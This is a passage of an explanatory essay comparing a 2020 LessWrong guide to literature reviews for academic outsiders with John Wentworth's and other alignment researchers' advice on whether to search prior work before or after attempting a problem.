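# Literature review for researchers outside academia: the 2020 LessWrong guide and John Wentworth's advice

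## The guide, its author and its readers

A literature review is the process of finding and studying earlier work on a question, or the document that summarises what was found. Universities teach students to do one, usually under a supervisor who already knows the field, while researchers outside universities mostly have to work it out for themselves. "Literature Review For Academic Outsiders: What, How, and Why" is a guide for people without that training and takes about fifteen minutes to read. Its author, who goes by the name namespace, published it on the blog The Last Rationalist and posted it to the forum LessWrong on 9 May 2020. LessWrong now lists it in *Literature Reviews*, the site's index of posts on the subject.

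LessWrong is a community blog and forum about how to reason and decide better. According to the EA Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in March 2009. Its members write about anything from diet to economics, and some researchers in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) publish most of their work there. The guide is for anyone on the site who does research, not specifically for alignment researchers. namespace has also posted essays on LessWrong about the fear of death and about "literary warrant", the library science principle that an index's vocabulary should come from the documents it describes.

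John Wentworth did not write the guide. He is an independent alignment researcher who has published advice of his own on reading, and he differs from namespace on when to do it. (The two did post on the same day. In LessWrong's archive for 9 May 2020, a project proposal by Wentworth on ageing comes directly below the guide.)

### What prompted the guide

namespace traces the decision to write the guide to one post, Benjamin Hoffman's *There Is a War* (2018). Hoffman argues there that the United States never came down from the economic mobilisation of the two world wars. The mechanism is taxation. Once a state demands payment in a currency, every household has to earn some of that currency, so work moves out of the home and towards whatever the state is buying. Hoffman builds this up through parables, including one about a street gang that issues its own money and breaks the knees of people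 who can't pay a yearly sum in it. Then he turns to history, for example to the share of Americans living in cities, which rose from 20% in 1860 to 64% after the Second World War. He credits the basic framework to the anthropologist David Graeber.

A reader replied bluntly that the post didn't appear to engage with economics at all. namespace half agreed, calling LessWrong "near completely devoid of scholarship", but told the reader that the complaint wasn't useful as written because it would fit most posts on the site with only a few words changed. namespace said a useful version would have pointed to the part of economics that Hoffman had missed, or explained how an intelligent non-academic might find it. namespace added a link to a Harvard tutorial on literature reviews, and the reader conceded the point.

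One commenter further down didn't see the problem, since anyone who knew introductory economics could follow the post. The commenter compared it with LessWrong's early writing on AI risk, which had mostly ignored the AI literature even though the analysis followed from ideas in standard textbooks. The critical reader answered that checking prior work always feels like a formality when you're already convinced you're right, and thought it very likely that relevant work existed, mainly on the monetary side. The reply was that in a field full of errors, citations can add more noise than signal. LessWrong's founding essays had cited the Robbers Cave experiment, a study of conflict between groups of boys at a summer camp, and its findings are now in serious doubt.

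The writer of that reply also identified the missing work as Modern Monetary Theory, a school of economics in which the obligation to pay taxes creates the demand for a state's currency. The writer thought that Hoffman's post largely overlapped with it and that Hoffman should have noted the similarity, though doing so probably wouldn't have changed his conclusions. So a relevant literature existed, and someone who knew its name could supply it in a sentence. Yet in the guide, two years later, namespace still describes Hoffman's subject as one that economists seem unlikely to study. This may be right about permanent mobilisation, but that is only part of the post. The description suggests how easy it is to overlook a literature, even when writing about how to find one.

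### Why the Harvard tutorial was not enough

namespace had two main complaints about the tutorial. It relied on Flash video, which was becoming hard to play, and it left out a great deal of tacit knowledge, the things that people around a university pick up without instruction.

The complaint about Flash is the weaker of these, because the opening lecture of Harvard Graduate School of Education's *The Literature Review* came with a full transcript and a printable handout. The complaint about tacit knowledge is much stronger, because the transcript shows that the lecturers were addressing graduate students. They begin by calling a literature review an inevitable part of being a graduate student. They say you might write one for a course assignment, a capstone project, a thesis or dissertation, or a journal article, and that one of its purposes is to show an instructor or thesis committee what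 you know. They warn that an advisor may assume students already understand what a review is, but a student with an advisor can ask. Ning Zou, answering a question for the school's library in 2021, describes the tutorial's later modules, which cover defining a question and then finding, managing, synthesising and writing up the literature. Zou offers research appointments to anyone who gets stuck, though the writing appointments are for the school's own students.

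The Harvard lecturers and namespace also mean somewhat different things by "literature review". The lecturers define it as an assessment of a body of research that addresses a research question, and "the literature" as all the scholarly writing on a topic. LessWrong's index defines only the document, an extended write-up that collects publications on a topic and often compares them, meant as a gateway to existing research and not as original research. namespace defines it first as a process, so someone can do a literature review without writing one. namespace also thinks a written review can produce new ideas by combining old ones, and puts most of their own research in this category.

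The guide also takes a broader view than Harvard of what to look for, since the best records of a subject sometimes come from practitioners rather than scholars. "Prior work" is a convenient term for anything already published or built that bears on the problem. For a programmer, this includes existing software as well as papers.

### What an academic outsider lacks

namespace has in mind a reader who has never set foot on a college campus, and tries to fill only the gaps in knowledge that such a person would have, with links to other guides for the rest. The term "academic outsider" is a bit broader than this. It covers anyone who does research without university training or a university post.

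The most visible handicap for researchers outside academia is limited access to papers. Many journals charge for their articles. Universities buy subscriptions for their staff and students, but outsiders have to buy articles one at a time or look for free copies.

The lack of colleagues is probably a bigger handicap. A doctoral student with a new idea can describe it to a supervisor or a fellow student and may hear within minutes that somebody tried it decades ago. An outsider can work on the same idea for months before finding this out. Vocabulary is a related problem, because a field's name for an idea is often not the one a newcomer would think of. An outsider can search, find nothing, and conclude that the idea is new. Each problem makes the other harder to fix. People learn much of a field's vocabulary from colleagues, and namespace warns that experts tend to dismiss strangers as cranks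 when their messages don't use it.

### Independent alignment research

Some alignment researchers work in roughly this position for a living. Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) partly describes what that is like ("agency" here means the theory of systems that pursue goals). He was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year, and chose his own research agenda. He had left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried a few different things over the following year, and received his first grant in late 2019. He never went to graduate school, though he says his undergraduate courses looked a lot like a PhD programme. He therefore lacked an academic post more than an academic education. The same was true of his intended readers, who he assumed already had technical skills at about graduate level, which makes them rather different from namespace's readers.

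In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth says that he and a collaborator now work mostly on natural abstraction. This is the idea that physical systems themselves favour certain concepts, so that very different minds would arrive at the same ones. His standard example is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion so quickly that soon only the total energy, the number of particles and the volume are useful for prediction, whether the observer is a human or a superintelligence.

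"Independent" means self-employed, first of all. Nobody hands the researcher a problem or checks whether it is a sensible one, and the researcher also has to persuade somebody to pay. In 2021 Wentworth's recommended funder was the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for early and speculative projects. An application took him about a day and the decision about a month. He also passed on, from one of the fund's managers, a rough model of who gets funded. Successful applicants usually had one of the following:

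- an application that clearly showed an understanding of the alignment problem and a real strategy for working on it, which was rare
- a reference from someone whom the managers already knew and trusted
- public writing, such as LessWrong posts, that showed the same understanding and strategy

Wentworth expected newcomers to depend mainly on their public writing. If he was right, knowing the prior work matters for their income as well as their research, because posts that repeat old ideas in their own terminology are unlikely to impress a grantmaker. Newcomers also can't count on anyone pointing out the repetition. According to Wentworth, many experienced researchers ignore posts they don't find promising, partly because explaining the problems takes a lot of work, but they are much more likely to respond when someone writes to them and asks.

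The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* grant report includes $50,000 for six months of general research by Wentworth. The fund's managers recommended this grant to a private funder because research that open-ended might have gone beyond what the fund could support. Two months spent rediscovering a published result, or on reading that turns out to be irrelevant, would use up a third of the grant, or about $17,000.

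The fund is now closing. Its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that they were stepping back and thought it right to close the fund because donors had trusted them in particular. EA Funds, the organisation behind it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017 totalling just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000. EA Funds has started a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which also accepts applications from individuals and expects most grants to be below $150,000. But the new team thinks the field has too few organisations, and much of its case to donors is about getting new ones started. It isn't clear yet whether lone researchers will find it harder to get money as a result.

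### A field without a paradigm

Wentworth calls alignment a preparadigmatic field, one whose researchers do not yet share basic concepts, methods or a list of problems. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, and Wentworth quotes his description of optics before Newton. In Kuhn's account, each writer felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations. They had no standard set of experiments or phenomena that everyone had to explain, so each chose their own, and in their books they often responded to rival schools as much as they studied nature.

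In a settled field, an outsider who finds the right textbook has most of the vocabulary and a fair idea of which problems are open. A preparadigmatic field may have no such textbook, and two authors can use different words for the same idea, or one word for two ideas, without noticing. A literature review there takes longer, and it is harder to tell when it is finished. Its results may also be worth less. Wentworth wrote in 2021 that his field's existing ways of framing its problems were almost certainly not enough and that it needed people to come up with new ones. Four years later he still described the main question he was working on as wide open.

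Ignoring prior work is still risky. Wentworth quotes Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, who has noticed that people who set out in a direction "no one else has tried" mostly end up in the most obvious one, which everyone else has tried. Wentworth tells newcomers to read quite a lot, partly so they don't repeat strategies that have already failed.

Wentworth and namespace agree that an outsider needs to know what others have done, but they disagree, mostly, about when to find out. namespace favours looking for prior work before putting much effort into one's own attempt, while Wentworth favours working on a problem alone for a while before reading what others did about it. Should someone with a new problem, few contacts and perhaps six months of money search first or try first?

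## The case for searching first: what the guide tells a reader to do

When namespace went back over all of their notes from 2015, the most common mistake they found was ignoring prior work. They put this down to not having had any rules for when to look, and the guide supplies four:

- Being stuck, or finding a subject hard to write about, usually means that you haven't read enough.
- If you want to write a post and haven't looked at the relevant literature, looking at it is part of writing the post.
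- A neat mental model is a reason to see what the literature has on it, whether you read the model somewhere or thought of it yourself.
- A hard technical problem calls for a look at what people have already tried.

These rules allow more work before searching than "search first" might suggest, since you can only get stuck on something you've started and can't look up your own model until you've thought of it. namespace mainly objects to putting a lot of effort into an idea without ever checking it.

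Another cue to search is a number that looks wrong. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, whose search advice namespace recommends, gives an example in *Internet Search Case Studies*. In March 2020 New York's mayor was refusing to close the city's schools, partly because 114,085 homeless children supposedly depended on them for services. That would have made about one in 70 New Yorkers a homeless schoolchild, which seemed far too many. The skill lay in noticing this, because the search itself was trivial. Gwern searched for the figure with the name of the group behind it and immediately found the press release. According to the release, 73,750 of the children were staying with relatives or friends, and only about 34,000 were in shelters.

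### What a search can save

The most obvious benefit of searching first is not having to redo other people's work. One project in the 2015 notes was a package manager, a program that installs other programs along with whatever they need to run. The hard part is handling conflicts, such as when one program needs version 1 of a shared library and another needs version 2. namespace filled many pages with ideas for resolving these conflicts. They never thought to look at how the systems behind .deb and .rpm files, which Linux users had relied on since the 1990s, handled them, let alone at research papers on the theory.

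namespace's general argument is that thinking is slow and expensive, so it makes sense to use thinking that others have already done. Without the mathematical literature, you would have to be a prodigy like Ramanujan to add anything to mathematics. They accept that a clever outsider sometimes beats all the experts, but don't think anyone should count on it. They also accept that some literatures are "mud moats", the economist Noah Smith's term for large bodies of weak work that mostly wear critics out.

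Even failed work is useful if it tells you which promising ideas don't work. Namespace's example is the Wright brothers, who knew the existing aerodynamic theory well. When their test flights didn't match it, they developed a new way to measure how the parts of an aeroplane performed, and namespace thinks the invention followed easily once they had the data. Without the earlier figures, they would have taken longer to realise that they lacked data. It's a good example, but it supports trying about as much as reading, since the brothers only found the mismatch by flying.

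A search can also turn up things you didn't know to look for. While working on an essay about motivation, namespace didn't know research on morale was relevant until they started reading about the psychology of soldiers.

The remaining two benefits are context and a common language. A 5,000-year-old sword is just rusty metal to someone who doesn't know where it came from, and namespace thinks readers treat ideas the same way. Writers who use a field's own terms are also more likely to get comments from its experts. But neither benefit is much of a reason to search early. Someone who reads the literature a month before publishing can still add the context and fix the vocabulary, but can't recover the time they spent on dependency conflicts.

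### How to search

namespace starts every project with the same thought experiment. Suppose that evidence for or against the idea exists somewhere in the world. Where is it? They picture the Earth from space and then zoom in on whatever would show them the answer, such as a photograph, a written observation or a physical remnant. For Hoffman's claim about permanent mobilisation, they would ask what the world would look like if it were true, then look for places where a comparison of before and after the world wars could settle the matter. Two data points with a line through them wouldn't be enough.

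Practitioners' records count too, so someone studying martial arts should look at the records martial artists keep, in any form. For academic work, namespace recommends Google Scholar, a search engine for scholarly writing that they think most web users don't know about.

Once you have one good paper, you can use the citation tree, the network formed by works citing earlier works. You can go backwards by reading the paper's reference list to see where its ideas came from, or sideways by looking for related work, such as other papers that draw on the same sources. You can also go forwards by using a database to find later papers that cite it. Gwern searched forwards from a study linking tofu in middle age to brain ageing. Google Scholar listed 176 works that cited the study, and a search within them for words like "randomized" left 121. The first reported no harm and a trend towards a benefit,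 and the other readable ones near the top also leaned towards benefits. Although this was only a quick skim, it made Gwern doubt the original claim.

According to namespace, citation formats are tedious for a reason. A link breaks when the page moves, but a full citation identifies the document itself, so a reader can look for another copy. The guide's link to one of the two tutorials it recommends soon broke, and a commenter posted a link to an archived version.

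People are sources too, and namespace thinks they may be the most important ones. The classic advice is to ask a librarian, but most scholars will also happily discuss their work with a stranger who respects their time. Asking people is also namespace's main suggestion for when you don't know what the relevant literature is called. namespace had often wanted to post a "Request For Literature" on LessWrong, and hoped the guide would make the idea clear enough to try. A commenter suggested Quora for complete beginners, since even mediocre answers there can help you learn the field's terms, and Stack Exchange for people who can already ask a better question.

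### The search for missionary morale

The guide's one worked example comes from the essay on motivation. namespace wanted to know why some people seem to get satisfaction out of hellish situations like the First World War. They first asked who would have recorded this and how those people would have framed it. They reasoned that most soldiers probably come to dislike war but a few like it, and that psychologists might have studied those few as a pathology. So they searched Google Scholar for "soldiers attitudes toward war". The first result was a volume of *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of US troops in the Second World War by Samuel Stouffer and colleagues.

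The book had a chapter on morale, which gave namespace a name for the subject. Its findings on combat didn't help, and namespace asked why. The soldiers had faced short bursts of extreme danger, whereas the essay's readers were more likely to spend years on research that nobody around them cared about.

namespace then needed a group of people whose lives were more like that, and whom somebody was likely to have studied. They thought of military intelligence officers, and then of spies, who live for years among people they are secretly working against. They also listed some others, including burnt-out PhD students, lone paratroopers, people surviving in the wilderness, and missionaries.

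The search on spies, for which namespace forgot to take notes, produced another useful term, "operational psychology". It also led namespace to undercover police work, which is similar but less secret. They read a paper on preparing an officer to play a role and then getting the officer out of it without too much damage, but that wasn't quite what they were looking for either. So they moved on to missionaries and searched for "missionary morale". The first result was a 1920 book called *Missionary Morale*.

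This query is simple, but hardly anyone who started from soldiers in the trenches would think of it. "Morale" came from the first search, and "missionary" came from working out exactly what was wrong with the soldiers. The session is less convincing as a model of thoroughness, because namespace praises citation trees at length but didn't follow a single citation here. The notes end at a book that was already a hundred years old, and checking later works that cite it might have turned up something more recent.

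### Too few results, or too many

namespace is much better on where to look than on what to do with a long list of results. The guide has almost nothing on skimming papers or choosing between them. It links to a talk by Candace Hastings, who explains how to find a field's most important scholars from citation counts, and for the search itself it sends readers to Gwern's *Internet Search Tips*.

Gwern uses the number of results to judge the query. A few hundred in Google Scholar is about right. Less than a page means the query is too specific and needs fewer words. If there are far too many, you can exclude a word that keeps bringing up the wrong kind of paper. It also helps to read the snippets and abstracts for technical terms that appear alongside yours, because one of them may be the more common name. You can sometimes guess the vocabulary from the methods. A study of college admissions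 probably uses logistic regression, a statistical technique whose results are given as odds, so it's worth adding "odds" to the search.

None of this works if you have the wrong term. Gwern recommends then reading a review article, a textbook or a Wikipedia page until you recognise your idea under a different name. This is probably the best tip on the page for an outsider, and it also gives them a place to start reading. The page also covers paywalls. Newcomers often overlook the links to free copies beside Google Scholar's results, and the Internet Archive has many scans that people miss because ordinary searches rank them too low.

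Searching can be fast with practice. Gwern took seven minutes to find a study that someone half remembered, which showed that Nobel laureates tend to have been students of other laureates. Queries like "factor predicting Nobel prize" failed, but putting "graduate student" in quotation marks next to "Nobel laureate" brought up a bare reference with the word "mutual" in its title. That soon led to a paper summarising the original research, in which Harriet Zuckerman found that 48 of 92 American laureates had worked under a laureate as students or assistants. But in that case, as in most of Gwern's examples, somebody already knew that the thing existed, whereas an outsider with a new idea usually doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

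In *OpenAI Scholars* (2020), a blog post published eight days after the guide, Katarina Slama describes searching Google Scholar for a few terms related to her project and getting 105,000 papers. She needs a full day to understand a paper properly, so reading them all would have taken 288 years. Although she had a new PhD and was on a training programme at OpenAI, she started the wrong way. She entered 50 papers into a spreadsheet, with columns for things like network architecture and usefulness, before she realised that she hadn't decided what the review was for.

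Slama's review was for a project proposal, so she first worked from what she already knew, but only for as long as it took to outline the proposal in bullet points. The gaps in the outline became the questions she researched, which gave her a reason to ignore most of the 105,000 papers. She stopped when the proposal was due, and asked readers to tell her if they knew a better way to decide that a review was finished.

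Slama also recalls a talk by the neuroscientist David Hubel, who said that he only really looked at papers that his advisor or his long-term collaborator Torsten Wiesel pointed out to him. Most outsiders don't have a Wiesel. Slama's own methods are easier to copy: she follows authors on Google Scholar and Twitter, and she wrote to several whose papers she had found and asked for an informal chat. Scientists in Louisiana, Greece and Australia agreed, and their papers were much less of a chore to read afterwards. (A recent PhD and a place at OpenAI may have helped with the replies.)

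Slama complained in her post that nobody seemed to have written an honest, practical recipe for a literature review. When she shared the post on LessWrong, a reader pointed out that Google Scholar has a huge number of papers on how to do one. She replied that the top results were mostly about writing formal reviews, which wasn't quite her subject, but agreed that some of the related guides would probably have helped her earlier in graduate school.

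### How readers responded to the guide

LessWrong's moderators curated the guide, recommending it to the whole site, and several of them endorsed it. The moderator who announced this was working to make LessWrong more scholarly, and liked that namespace explained why to do a review as well as how. But the moderator didn't want reviews to become too high a barrier to posting. They saw a lot of value in thinking something through afresh, and thought an uninformed post sometimes starts a discussion that gives people a reason to survey the literature properly. This is fairly close to Wentworth's view, though the moderator was talking about when to publish and Wentworth about how to do research.

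The strongest support came from a commenter with about 20 years in academic and industrial research, who believed that almost nobody spends nearly enough time in the library. With hundreds of thousands of scientists before you, somebody has very probably tried your idea already, and the hard part is finding their work among thousands of small communities that rarely talk to each other. The commenter's example was a 1983 paper from Egypt that described exactly why a project wasn't working, which is much better to learn two weeks into the project than five years in.

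That is only one story, and people remember useful searches better than ones that found nothing. But it does show that a search can take a few days when five years are at stake. Even this commenter, though, imagined searching two weeks after the start.

### Reviews as an outsider's contribution

People often ask namespace how they can contribute to LessWrong's project without an institution behind them, and namespace suggests writing literature reviews. A review takes time but little money, you can do it at home, and you learn skills that are useful for almost anything else.

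The 2025 shallow review of technical AI safety, a project of the consultancy Arb Research, mostly supports this. The reviewers say they aren't specialists in almost any of the work they cover, and they spent only about two hours on each entry. They processed all the year's posts on the Alignment Forum and every alignment paper on arXiv, the free repository where scientists share papers before peer review. The review sorts about 800 links by research agenda and explains the purpose of each agenda in a sentence or two. One reader said it helps them understand the layout of the field a bit better every year.

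At two hours each, the review's roughly 80 entries would take 160 hours, or a month of full-time work, not counting the time spent collecting the papers. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the work. The review also contained mistakes. Someone from AE Studio, a company with an entry in the review, reported that three of its outputs were listed under titles that didn't exist and that a link to a critique led to a placeholder address. This person suspected that a language model was responsible. The authors told another reader that they had written the review entirely themselves and had noted the specific ways they used language models. Readers who rely on the review have to trust that someone checked its 800 links.

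Publishing a review on arXiv has become harder. In *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer science section announced that it would only consider review articles and position papers that a journal or conference had already accepted after peer review. The section's reasons, as quoted by 404 Media, were that it was getting hundreds of reviews a month, that language models had made them easy to produce, and that too many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv presented this as stricter enforcement of an existing rule. It had never officially taken many reviews, but had made exceptions for interesting ones by researchers it knew. Those exceptions can't have helped many outsiders. MEXC (2025) reported that researchers were divided, and that some warned the change would hurt people early in their careers.

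The shallow review might well have failed this test, since its authors describe it as mostly a list of lists. But a list is very useful to a newcomer if its authors chose the entries carefully, and a moderator with hundreds of reviews to get through can't easily tell whether they did.

A second restriction, in force since 1 October 2026, limits each person to submitting two papers a month to arXiv and having three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and those in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Avasthi (2026), a critic of both policies, points out that rejected papers count towards the limit, and objects that volunteers' spare time now decides how much science gets on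 the record. This is a reasonable complaint on behalf of someone whose AI agents run analyses overnight, but the limit hardly affects a person writing reviews by hand, who would struggle to finish two good ones in a month.

A less conspicuous rule probably matters more. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from someone who already publishes on arXiv, whereas previously an academic email address was enough (Gault 2026). Newcomers at universities have lost a shortcut that outsiders never had, but they still have an advantage, because a doctoral student can usually find an endorser nearby. Universities can also offer their own people somewhere else to publish. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, has invited Stanford authors to post the computer science reviews that arXiv no longer takes, and gives each one a permanent identifier.

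An outsider can still post a review on LessWrong, which is what namespace had in mind. But namespace also argues that academic publication protects a writer's work by placing it in a network of citations that later scholars will search, and that work published elsewhere may be overlooked. Even a good review gets much less of that protection if it exists only as a forum post.

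## The case for trying first: John Wentworth's advice and the replies to it

Five months before namespace posted the guide, LessWrong users discussed nearly the opposite advice. Kaj Sotala, a long-standing contributor, opened the discussion on 13 December 2019 with the question *Under what circumstances is "don't look at existing research" good advice?* Sotala had noticed that people on the site often recommended not looking at existing research, although people who try this in physics tend to become cranks. The advice can't simply be limited to young fields, because philosophy is old and people still seem to benefit from thinking for themselves in it. Even physics probably has some open questions where the existing work doesn't help.

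Wentworth replied the same day. He recommended trying first even on problems others have already solved, and gave two examples from his own experience.

One was 3-SAT, a famous computer science problem. You get a list of conditions, each of which specifies true or false for three variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. You have to say whether any combination of values meets every condition. It's easy to check whether a given combination works, but in 2019 nobody knew a method that would always find a working one quickly when the list was long.

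Wentworth spent a month on this. He was unlikely to solve it, but a month is long enough to find out why it's hard. For example, most people who try will soon think of guessing the value of one variable, simplifying the list and carrying on. This works well until a guess is wrong and you have to go back. In the worst case, each extra variable doubles the number of guesses. Someone who has tried this will find a textbook chapter on search algorithms much easier to follow.

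The other example was a set of market models. Wentworth later found that he had rederived much of Arrow-Debreu equilibrium theory, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu developed in the 1950s. The theory gives conditions under which some set of prices will balance supply and demand in every market at once.

In both cases Wentworth read the literature afterwards. He argues for trying first because he thinks a serious attempt makes the reading more useful. His market models had a different purpose from namespace's package manager, though namespace might reply that both meant spending a long time on work that others had finished decades earlier. Rederiving a theory is a terrible way to get the working program namespace wanted, but it is a good way to understand the theory, which was Wentworth's aim with markets.

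It also matters that the theory Wentworth rederived was correct. He had learned a lot of mathematics as an undergraduate, and someone without it could easily spend the same time on a wrong model, then find it harder to give up.

### What Wentworth would read early

Wentworth recommends more reading in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He advises starting it early to avoid strategies that have already failed and to pick up enough jargon to explain your own ideas.

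Neither requires reading in depth. Wentworth suggests at least skimming a list of posts and reading further only in those closest to what you want to do. He also suggests leaving questions or attempted summaries in the comments, because people often reply. He adds that it's a very promising sign if a published strategy you read seems obviously wrong to you for reasons most LessWrong users wouldn't see.

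For people who already have a broad technical background, Wentworth's main advice is still to "take a stab at the problem and see how it goes". Students can try this too, perhaps over a summer, to find out which tools they need to learn.

Wentworth warns that if an idea uses only the tools that most people in alignment already have, such as programming and a bit of machine learning, someone may already have done it. He still advises writing it up, but he recommends using knowledge that others in the field lack. His own sources include systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

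This suggests, roughly, that you can safely go longer without searching when fewer people bring your skills to the problem. A programmer who applies ordinary programming skills to a problem that all programmers have, as namespace did, should probably search on the first day, while a biologist who applies an unusual piece of biology to alignment can wait longer.

### Reading papers for gears

Wentworth also explained how he reads scientific papers, in another LessWrong post from 2019. Most advice on the site about papers was about judging a single claim, such as whether a drug reduces the risk of a disease. Wentworth usually wants a gears-level model, meaning a model of the causes inside a system and how they affect each other, so he only cares whether the drug works if the answer tells him something about the body. The usual checks on statistics and incentives still apply, but he adds advice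 for readers who want such a model.

Wentworth recommends reading papers that aren't directly about the headline goal. Papers that claim a cure are especially prone to publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published and negative ones not to be, because both journalists and journals like cures. A study of how three obscure proteins interact has much less of this problem, because the few people who care about the question will find any answer interesting.

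He also distrusts theories that mostly appear in the background sections of papers. Scientists have little reason to criticize a colleague who may review their next paper, so people can keep repeating a theory long after the evidence contradicts it. His example is the claim, repeated in review articles and textbooks, that blood vessels stiffen with age because they lose elastin, a stretchy protein, and rely more on collagen, which is much stiffer. When Wentworth looked for studies that measured the ratio of the two proteins in rats and humans, most found no significant change with age, and one found more elastin in older people.

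This is a problem for anyone following Gwern's advice to start with a review article when they don't know the right terms. A review is still a good place to learn them, but readers need to check its claims against the original measurements.

Wentworth gives similar advice about how scientists describe their own results. Many papers call atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in arteries, a universal sign of ageing in humans, and many say it's practically absent in poor countries. The data fit neither description very well. The disease increases rapidly with age in every population studied, but from very different levels. In 1950s India it was about a third as common as in Boston in most age groups.

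### Mediation

Wentworth's most important guideline is to look for mediation, where one variable affects another through a third. Almost everything in a body correlates with everything else, but few things are directly connected, so you learn much more about how the system works from finding a mediator than from finding another correlation.

In an invented example, a trial gives a drug to 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000, then records who falls ill and whether each person's level of a certain hormone is high or low.

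| Invented data | High hormone | Low hormone | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 240 of 800 ill (30%) | 20 of 200 ill (10%) | 260 of 1,000 ill (26%) |
| Drug | 56 of 200 ill (28%) | 64 of 800 ill (8%) | 120 of 1,000 ill (12%) |

The drug appears to cut the risk by 14 percentage points, from 26% to 12%. But the difference is 2 points among people with high hormone levels and also 2 points among people with low levels. The other 12 points come from the drug moving people from the high group to the low one. So the drug works mainly by lowering the hormone, and another treatment that lowers it might work too.

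This conclusion is reliable only if nothing else affects both the hormone and the disease. If older people had higher hormone levels and also fell ill more often for unrelated reasons, the hormone would look more important than it was. Giving people the drug at random doesn't solve this, because nobody assigned their hormone levels at random. The best check is a different study that changes the hormone directly.

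That is one reason Wentworth prefers a range of dissimilar papers to many similar ones. Ten trials of the same drug can establish very precisely that it works, but they may all leave out the same part of the explanation for why it works.

### The thymus example

Wentworth illustrates this by asking whether the shrinking of the thymus with age could be one cause of cancer in old age. The thymus is an organ that trains immune cells to tell the body's own cells from invaders.

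He read about what makes the thymus shrink instead of searching for papers on the thymus and cancer. He found that when mice aged 18 to 24 months are castrated, the whole organ grows back in about two weeks and their immune cells return to a youthful state. If the theory is right, castration should protect old mice against cancer. He looked for evidence and found a roughly century-old study in which about 50% of castrated old mice resisted an implanted tumour, compared with about 5% of the other old mice. Castration made no difference in young mice.

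The result in young mice is the most informative part. The thymus theory predicts that castration won't protect them, because they already have a working thymus. Castration changes far more than the thymus, and sex hormones might simply help tumours grow, but in that case castration should probably have protected the young mice as well.

Wentworth doesn't think this justifies much confidence. He wants more studies of different kinds, especially in humans, and at least a couple directly on the link between the thymus and cancer. His advice about ignoring labels also applies to his own description of the old study. He says it showed that castration prevents age-related cancer, but the figures he gives are for resistance to an implanted tumour, which is different from not developing one.

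This is a kind of literature searching that namespace would recognise. As with the missionaries, the useful query came from working out what the last set of papers implied. But Wentworth's method requires him to have some kind of model before he can form a query, which helps explain why he likes to think about a problem first.

### The stronger version

Sotala's question was partly a response to Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who went further than Wentworth. In *How I do research* (2019), Turner describes staring at a problem alone while ignoring existing thinking as much as possible. He wanted to avoid anchoring on other people's ideas, and he expected them to be confused and unhelpful. He thought the approach was reasonable for a field as young as alignment, and for philosophical problems where the hard part is finding the right definitions, but not for physics or abstract algebra.

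Turner's examples are not very reassuring. He once wondered whether "responsibility for outcomes" has a simple core, decided almost at once that it doesn't, and never looked at what philosophers had written about it. He calls this the right move, but it's hard to see how he could know without reading any of them. He also worked on low impact, the problem of getting an AI to do its job without large side effects, and started by thinking about vases the AI might break. This helped at first, but he later decided it had been a red herring, which shows that people can anchor on their own ideas too.

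Turner has since put a disclaimer on the copy on his own website. As of 2024 the post no longer describes how he does research, and he neither endorses nor renounces its examples.

Sotala also quotes a field guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He finds a similar attitude in it, though its advice is milder than Turner's. The guide discourages people from thinking of research as studying first and contributing later, because people who do end up absorbing information for its own sake. It advises them to follow the questions that interest them and go back to the papers when those questions require it. Someone who takes this advice might still read several papers in the first week.

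### When to stop thinking and read

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued in the same thread for reading as soon as you have a question. This is compatible with MIRI's advice, since the question still comes first, but it rules out Wentworth's month on 3-SAT. The case for it is that when you have a clear question, you know what an answer would look like, so you can dismiss most papers quickly, and finding the right one may save you from having to attempt the problem yourself.

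Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, proposed thinking about the problem yourself first, then reading what others have done, then combining the two. If many talented people have worked on a problem for years, she advised thinking about it long enough to see why it's hard, and usually not much longer. If few people have tried, you can reasonably continue until you get stuck. She also acknowledged that thinking first is sometimes useless, for instance when the answer depends on data you don't have.

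Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher with a background in physics, agreed with this order. He thought people on LessWrong often skipped the reading or gave up when it was difficult.

Kosoy and namespace agree more than the two slogans suggest, because both treat being stuck as a sign that you should read. They differ most about a new idea that is going well. Kosoy would let you carry on for a while if the field isn't crowded, whereas namespace treats a neat model as reason enough to search the literature.

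### Is reinvention a mistake?

The argument came up again in 2024, when a computational physicist wrote on LessWrong that you need to catch up on the existing discussion before you start any project or enter any field. By the physicist's generous estimate, the site's community and the overlapping effective altruism movement had about 20,000 members, or one in 60,000 people in the developed world. The physicist concluded that somebody else had probably already thought of most of their new ideas, and added that talking to an expert for an hour or two could save months of work.

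Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who also trained as a physicist, thought this was much too strong. He argued that time spent understanding earlier thinkers is time not spent working out the answer, and that people should use whatever mixture of the two gets them there fastest. Byrnes often works something out while assuming he's probably reinventing it, because finding the original isn't worth his time. Sometimes a commenter then points him to the earlier work, and he is grateful but doesn't think anything has gone wrong. He accepts that some people on the site read too little, but says others read too much.

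This works well for Byrnes because some of his readers know the literature and will tell him about it. Newcomers often don't have such readers, and if they get no comments, they can't tell whether the idea was new or nobody bothered to reply. Byrnes's approach also saves the writer time partly by taking up readers' time.

Another commenter gave a better reason for trying first. A published solution often looks obvious to people who have never struggled with the problem, and trying to solve it themselves helps them appreciate what the solution achieved.

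### The dispute over Wentworth's own research

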